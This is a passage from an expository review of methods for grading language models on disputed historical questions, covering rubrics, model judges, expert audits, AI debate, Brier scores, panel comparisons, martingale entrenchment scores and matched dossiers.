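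The same conflict could easily arise over the minister. One answer might trace the newspaper's account to the trial testimony but give an overconfident probability, while another might miss the copying but give a sensible probability. Assigning points to each criterion would determine which answer scores higher, but historians may well disagree about how many points each criterion deserves.

Clearer wording in a rubric can also make model judges agree more with each other without bringing them closer to human experts. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five model judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, grade news summaries, medical conversations and chat replies. They then had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the clauses of each rubric on which the judges disagreed most. On the summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is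 perfect, while rewriting the same number of other clauses had almost no effect. But the judges' agreement with the human experts did not improve. On the other two datasets, neither agreement among the judges nor agreement with the experts improved significantly.

Some terms can't be defined without taking a side. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that political and theoretical traditions differ on what words such as "objectivity" and "appropriate coverage" mean. One historian might think appropriate coverage of the Reichstag fire gives equal space to the theory that an SA squad set it and the theory that a lone arsonist did, while another might consider that absurd. Anyone who defines the term precisely enough to end their disagreement has to decide part of the dispute.

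*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that an item can have several correct ratings, depending on how the rater reads the instructions, even when the task is to rate factual accuracy. Graders could therefore mark every score they would defend. If one historian marks "one or two points" and another marks "two points", they don't disagree, but if one marks "none" and the other "two", the conflict is worth investigating.

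### How well model judges match people

Gao and colleagues chose the judge for their benchmark on the Chinese imperial examinations by comparing six models with historians on 50 sampled cases. Models and historians marked each rubric criterion as met or not met. DeepSeek-R1's marks were closest to the historians', with an average correlation of 0.77.

A correlation shows that a judge ranks answers much as the historians do, but not that it gives the same marks. A judge that marked every answer ten points lower than the historians did would still have a perfect correlation. The reported correlation of 0.77 is probably also a little too high, because Gao and colleagues picked the best of six models as the judge using the same 50 cases. That judge, DeepSeek-R1, was also one of the 18 models it graded and finished near the top, so a second judge would have been a useful check. Since the benchmark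 leaves out the most contested questions, the correlation is weak evidence about how well a judge would grade answers to questions that divide historians.

Ortu and colleagues use three models as judges in their benchmark on historical revisionism. To check the judges, they had five people independently label 30 responses. The people agreed with one another only moderately, at 0.56 on a scale that corrects for chance. The judges' majority vote matched the people's majority vote 86.2% of the time, or 0.72 on the same scale. Ortu and colleagues conclude that the judges are at least as consistent as people. But a majority of five is steadier than any one of its members, so two majorities should agree more than two individuals do, even if the judges are no better than the people.

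The three judges also agreed less when they had to make finer distinctions. They agreed on 78% of responses when deciding whether a response was closer to the factual account, but on only 59% when placing non-factual responses on a four-point scale.

No professional historian helped build this dataset or grade the answers, and Ortu and colleagues warn that the scores are not an expert verdict. They add that their own background shaped the reference accounts, and that a judge may respond to similar wording even when the meaning differs. Human and model judges can therefore agree with each other while relying on the same flawed reference.

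### Auditing disputed labels

Experts working alone can make many mistakes without noticing. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports, each in a field where they had published a peer-reviewed paper as first author. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the researchers had planted errors in about four fifths of these. The specialists knew that some claims were tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, but they judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Rejecting every test claim would have scored over 80%, so the specialists must have accepted many of the planted errors.

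An AI agent then checked the same claims and had to submit its evidence whenever it disagreed with the recorded label. The specialist, now acting as an auditor, compared the two explanations and changed the label only if the agent's was stronger. Over three audits, accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and then 90.9%. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 in the first two audits and on GPT-5 in the third.

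In the first audit, the agent alone was right about 73% of the time. Specialists who had been wrong accepted a correct agent's argument in 80% of cases, and those who had been right gave in to a mistaken agent in only 17%. The specialists and the agent together therefore did better than either alone. The audits took fairly little of the specialists' time, since nearly two thirds of it went to the first unaided round. Some of the gain may have come simply from the specialists looking at the claims again.

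This method would suit the factual parts of a historical rubric, such as whether anyone could have read a letter before the dossier's closing date. It is riskier for the verdict on an open dispute. Huang and colleagues could show that the changes were improvements because they knew the right answers to the hidden claims. If an agent argued skilfully for one theory of the Reichstag fire, it might persuade the graders one by one, and nobody could tell whether their agreement reflected greater accuracy.

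### Debate before judges with strong beliefs

Graders may also need help keeping their own beliefs from biasing their judgments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people in the United States with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether factual claims about the disease were true. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, and in others a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one side, which was right about half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments.

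| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Both groups were more accurate after a debate than after hearing one adviser, but for the sceptics the 4.7-point difference was not statistically significant. A single adviser did the most harm when arguing for the wrong answer to judges who had started with the right one. Only 49% of those judges kept the right answer. Showing graders a single AI-written assessment before they mark may carry a similar risk.

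Debate also made the judges' confidence more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.231 when they heard both sides and 0.335 when they heard a single adviser. But always stating 50% would have scored 0.25, so the judges who heard both sides did only slightly better. Rahman and colleagues also tested debate on claims about climate change, but only with model judges, so the study does not show that debate helps people with strong views on climate.

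*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 human judgments on little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Weighted votes among several people gave the best result, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

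Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. When a panel of similar judges discussed a case, a minority that was right gave up its answer more often than a minority that was wrong corrected its own. The opposite happened in more diverse panels.

These findings suggest that historians should record their marks before discussing them, and that a panel on the Reichstag fire should include both camps. Each grader could also read arguments for and against a mark before giving it. But both studies used questions with known answers, and after a debate the human judges still got about 30% of them wrong in the first study and 42% in the second, so a panel that agrees after hearing both sides may still be wrong.

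### Scoring against later evidence or a panel

For disputes that later evidence settled, such as Katyn, testers can use the Brier score instead of graders. It is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome.

The weakness is that luck can heavily affect the scores when there are few disputes. Suppose the evidence in each of 20 disputes supports a probability of exactly 0.7. A model that always gives a probability of 0.7 should score better than an overconfident one that always gives 0.9. But by chance, the overconfident model will score better about 11% of the time and tie another 13% of the time. A test therefore needs many settled disputes, but few disputes have both a rich set of documents and a clear resolution.

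For an open dispute, testers can ask a panel of historians to read the dossier and state their probabilities, then measure how far the model's probability is from the panel's. Suppose ten historians read a dossier on the Reichstag fire. Five give a probability of 0.9 that van der Lubbe acted alone, and the other five give 0.3.

| Model's probability | Average squared distance from all ten | Squared distance from the nearest historian |
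|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.06 |

The middle column favours 0.6, an answer that none of the ten historians would give. This always happens with a split panel. If *q* is the model's probability and *p* stands for the historians' probabilities, then:

average of (*q* − *p*)² = (*q* − average of *p*)² + variance of *p*

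The variance among the historians' answers is the same for every model, so a model that gives the panel's average always scores best. Measuring the distance from the nearest historian removes the reward for averaging, but it gives a perfect score to any model that copies one camp. If the nearest historian's probability is 0.90, it also scores an answer of 0.99 almost as well as an answer of 0.90.

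Testers could ask the model to predict how the panel will divide, which at least preserves the split. But that would mainly test whether the model knows the historians' opinions, which it could learn from their books. Whoever selects the panel also strongly influences the result. With seven historians from the first camp and three from the second, the average would be 0.72, even though the dossier is the same.

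### Rubrics for the handling of sources

Rubrics award points for how the model uses the documents, not for its verdict. On the 1944 Katyn dossier, a model might earn one point for noting that the Soviet secret police controlled the graves before Burdenko arrived, another for explaining that Goebbels's motive accounts for the publicity but not the killings, and a third for noticing that Soviet officials never told the Poles the story they later told the world. Historians can agree on all three points even if they would assign different probabilities to a given verdict.

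An answer could make all of these points, then give even odds as if none of them mattered, and still get full marks. The project behind *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* had a similar problem when it rewarded an unnamed model in training for the share of a human author's considerations that its answer mentioned. The model became better at thinking of considerations, but its judgement did not obviously improve. A rubric for historical disputes therefore needs at least one criterion that compares the answer's probability with the evidence it describes.

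When the two camps can't agree on a criterion, testers can keep a version of the rubric for each camp and report both scores. An answer that scores well on only one version probably relies on that camp's assumptions, which an average of the two scores would hide.

### Checks that need no answer key

A grader can find some errors from the model's probabilities alone. If a model gives four rival explanations of the Reichstag fire probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, they add up to 1.2, so at least one must be wrong. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5 32B followed probability rules of this kind on forecasting questions. When the models answered related questions in separate conversations, their answers broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions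 were in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

A model can pass such a check by giving consistent probabilities that have nothing to do with the dossier. Filbry and colleagues therefore also built an invented world of proteins in which they specified every probability and could calculate the right answer. Models updated their estimates badly without step-by-step reasoning, but with it Gemma 4 31B matched an ideal reasoner on the simpler version. If such a model misjudges a historical dossier, it has probably misjudged how likely each document would be under each explanation, because it can do the arithmetic that follows.

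The martingale test examines how a model revises its probability estimate as it reads documents. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one, and a rational reader's probability has this property. Each document may raise or lower the estimate, but the starting figure should not predict the average change. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes the property as a necessary condition for Bayesian learning when the order of the data carries no information, and cites a 2024 study in which language models violated it.

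He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measurement. For each question they recorded a model's belief before and after reasoning, then fitted a straight line through all the questions:

change in belief = *M* × starting belief + constant + error

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. For a rational reader it should be close to zero. A positive score means that high starting beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. For example, a model's belief might move from 0.8 to an average of 0.86 on some disputes, and from 0.2 to an average of 0.14 on others. The changes differ by 0.12 and the starting beliefs by 0.6, so *M* is 0.12 / 0.6 = 0.2.

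The study tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models, all from 2024 and 2025. The models forecast events, considered contested opinions from an online debating forum, and predicted whether a conference would accept academic papers. With step-by-step reasoning, the entrenchment score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and instructions. The average for a single step of reasoning was 0.037 on forecasts, 0.086 on academic papers and 0.103 on contested opinions, so models were most entrenched on the questions without an answer key. Telling models to think critically lowered the overall average only from 0.075 to 0.072.

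Higher scores went with less accurate forecasts, which supports using the test where accuracy can't be measured. For academic papers, He and colleagues could not show the same link, possibly because acceptance decisions are inconsistent. They measured belief indirectly, by having GPT-4o read each stage of the reasoning and rate how strongly it supported a claim. Its ratings correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human raters.

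For historical disputes, testers could ask a model for a probability after a short introduction and again after the full dossier. This would extend the method of He et al., who studied a model's own reasoning and did not test its response to new outside evidence. The extension has three pitfalls.

A model that ignores the dossier and never changes its mind scores exactly zero, the same as a perfect reader.

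A model can look entrenched when its starting estimates are merely too close to 0.5. Suppose it starts at 0.6 on a group of claims of which 80% are true, and at 0.4 on a group of which 20% are true. If the dossiers are good and the model reads them well, it will end at 0.8 and 0.2 on average. Its *M* is then 0.4 / 0.2 = 2, which is very high even though the model has only corrected its underconfidence.

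Testers should choose a fair mixture of disputes with surprising and unsurprising outcomes. If they select cases like Katyn because the outcome surprised people, a rational reader will start on the wrong side more often than usual and then move toward the right one. The slope will then be negative even though the reader has reasoned correctly.

### Matched dossiers

To detect a model that never changes its answer, testers use matched dossiers, which are several versions of one case that differ in a single fact about a witness. They give each version to the model in a new conversation. In the minister's case, suppose a prison guard supports the subordinate's accusation. The probabilities below start from even odds and use the multipliers from the earlier calculation, 2 for an accuser with a motive and 10 for one without.

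| What the dossier reports about the guard | Multiplier for the guard's statement | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Overheard the minister give the order and gains nothing by saying so | 10 | 0.95 |
| The same, but comes from a different town | 10 | 0.95 |
| Overheard the order, but expects a pardon for naming the minister | 2 | 0.80 |
| Only repeats what the subordinate told him | 1 | 0.67 |

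Historians have to agree that the hope of a pardon weakens the statement, that repeating somebody else's story weakens it further, and that the guard's home town is irrelevant, but they don't have to accept these figures. A model earns a point for each comparison it gets right. The version with a different town is essential because otherwise a model could score well by lowering its estimate whenever it detected any change.

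Each version needs a new conversation because Filbry and colleagues found that models are much more consistent within one conversation than across several. A model that saw two versions together could also work out what the test was about. But models may give different answers to the same dossier on different occasions, so testers have to run each version several times and count only changes larger than this ordinary variation.

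Historians agree more easily on which way an estimate should move than on how far, which limits the test. A model that lowered its estimate from 0.95 to 0.90 when the guard turned out to be repeating hearsay would pass despite reacting far too little. Testers can partly fix this by converting the answers into odds and failing any change that every historian on the panel considers too small. In this example, the odds should fall from 20 to 2, but a drop from 0.95 to 0.90 only halves them.

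Changing only one fact is also hard. A guard who hopes for a pardon is presumably in trouble himself, so he may have been closer to the crime and better informed. And historians may not always agree on whether a change makes testimony stronger or weaker. If the guard is the minister's nephew, his accusation may count for more because he is speaking against his own family, or for less because he expects to inherit. Testers should ask the panel about each pair in advance and drop any its members disagree on.

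### Does this grading reward hedging?

A critic could object that this grading teaches models to be bland. A model could score well by giving every explanation a middling probability, mentioning both camps and following the majority. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* counts such behaviour as a failure of truth-seeking, but vagueness in particular is hard to detect. The project tried to measure it by checking whether an answer helped another model predict related facts, and the attempt failed.

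Graders can discourage hedging by asking for a probability for each explanation, which leaves no room for vague wording. The Brier score also penalises unnecessary caution. If the evidence supports 0.9, a model that says 0.9 can expect a score of 0.09, while one that says 0.5 gets a worse score of 0.25. In matched dossiers, a model that always answers 0.5 gets only the comparison about the guard's home town right.

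Training results support the same conclusion. When the same project trained an unnamed model to get better Brier scores on forecasting questions, the model became better calibrated and also better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Learning to hedge would not by itself have produced the second improvement. The trained model also became somewhat less likely to adjust its answers to avoid offence.

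The complaint about consensus is harder to answer. It helps to include settled disputes in which most experts were wrong, since a model that always follows the majority will lose points on them. On an open dispute, though, scoring a model by its distance from a panel of experts penalises dissent whether or not it is justified. A model that favoured a lone arsonist for the Reichstag fire in 1958 would have scored badly, though Tobias began to change historians' minds the following year.

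Rubrics have a milder form of the same problem, because the historians who write them may not think of an argument that nobody has made yet. Graders can give credit for any new argument that historians in both camps rate as sound, including those who reject its conclusion. For disputes that are still open, testers can report how far a model's views are from the panel's without scoring the difference. They can instead score the model on matched dossiers, which it can pass whatever it believes about the fire.
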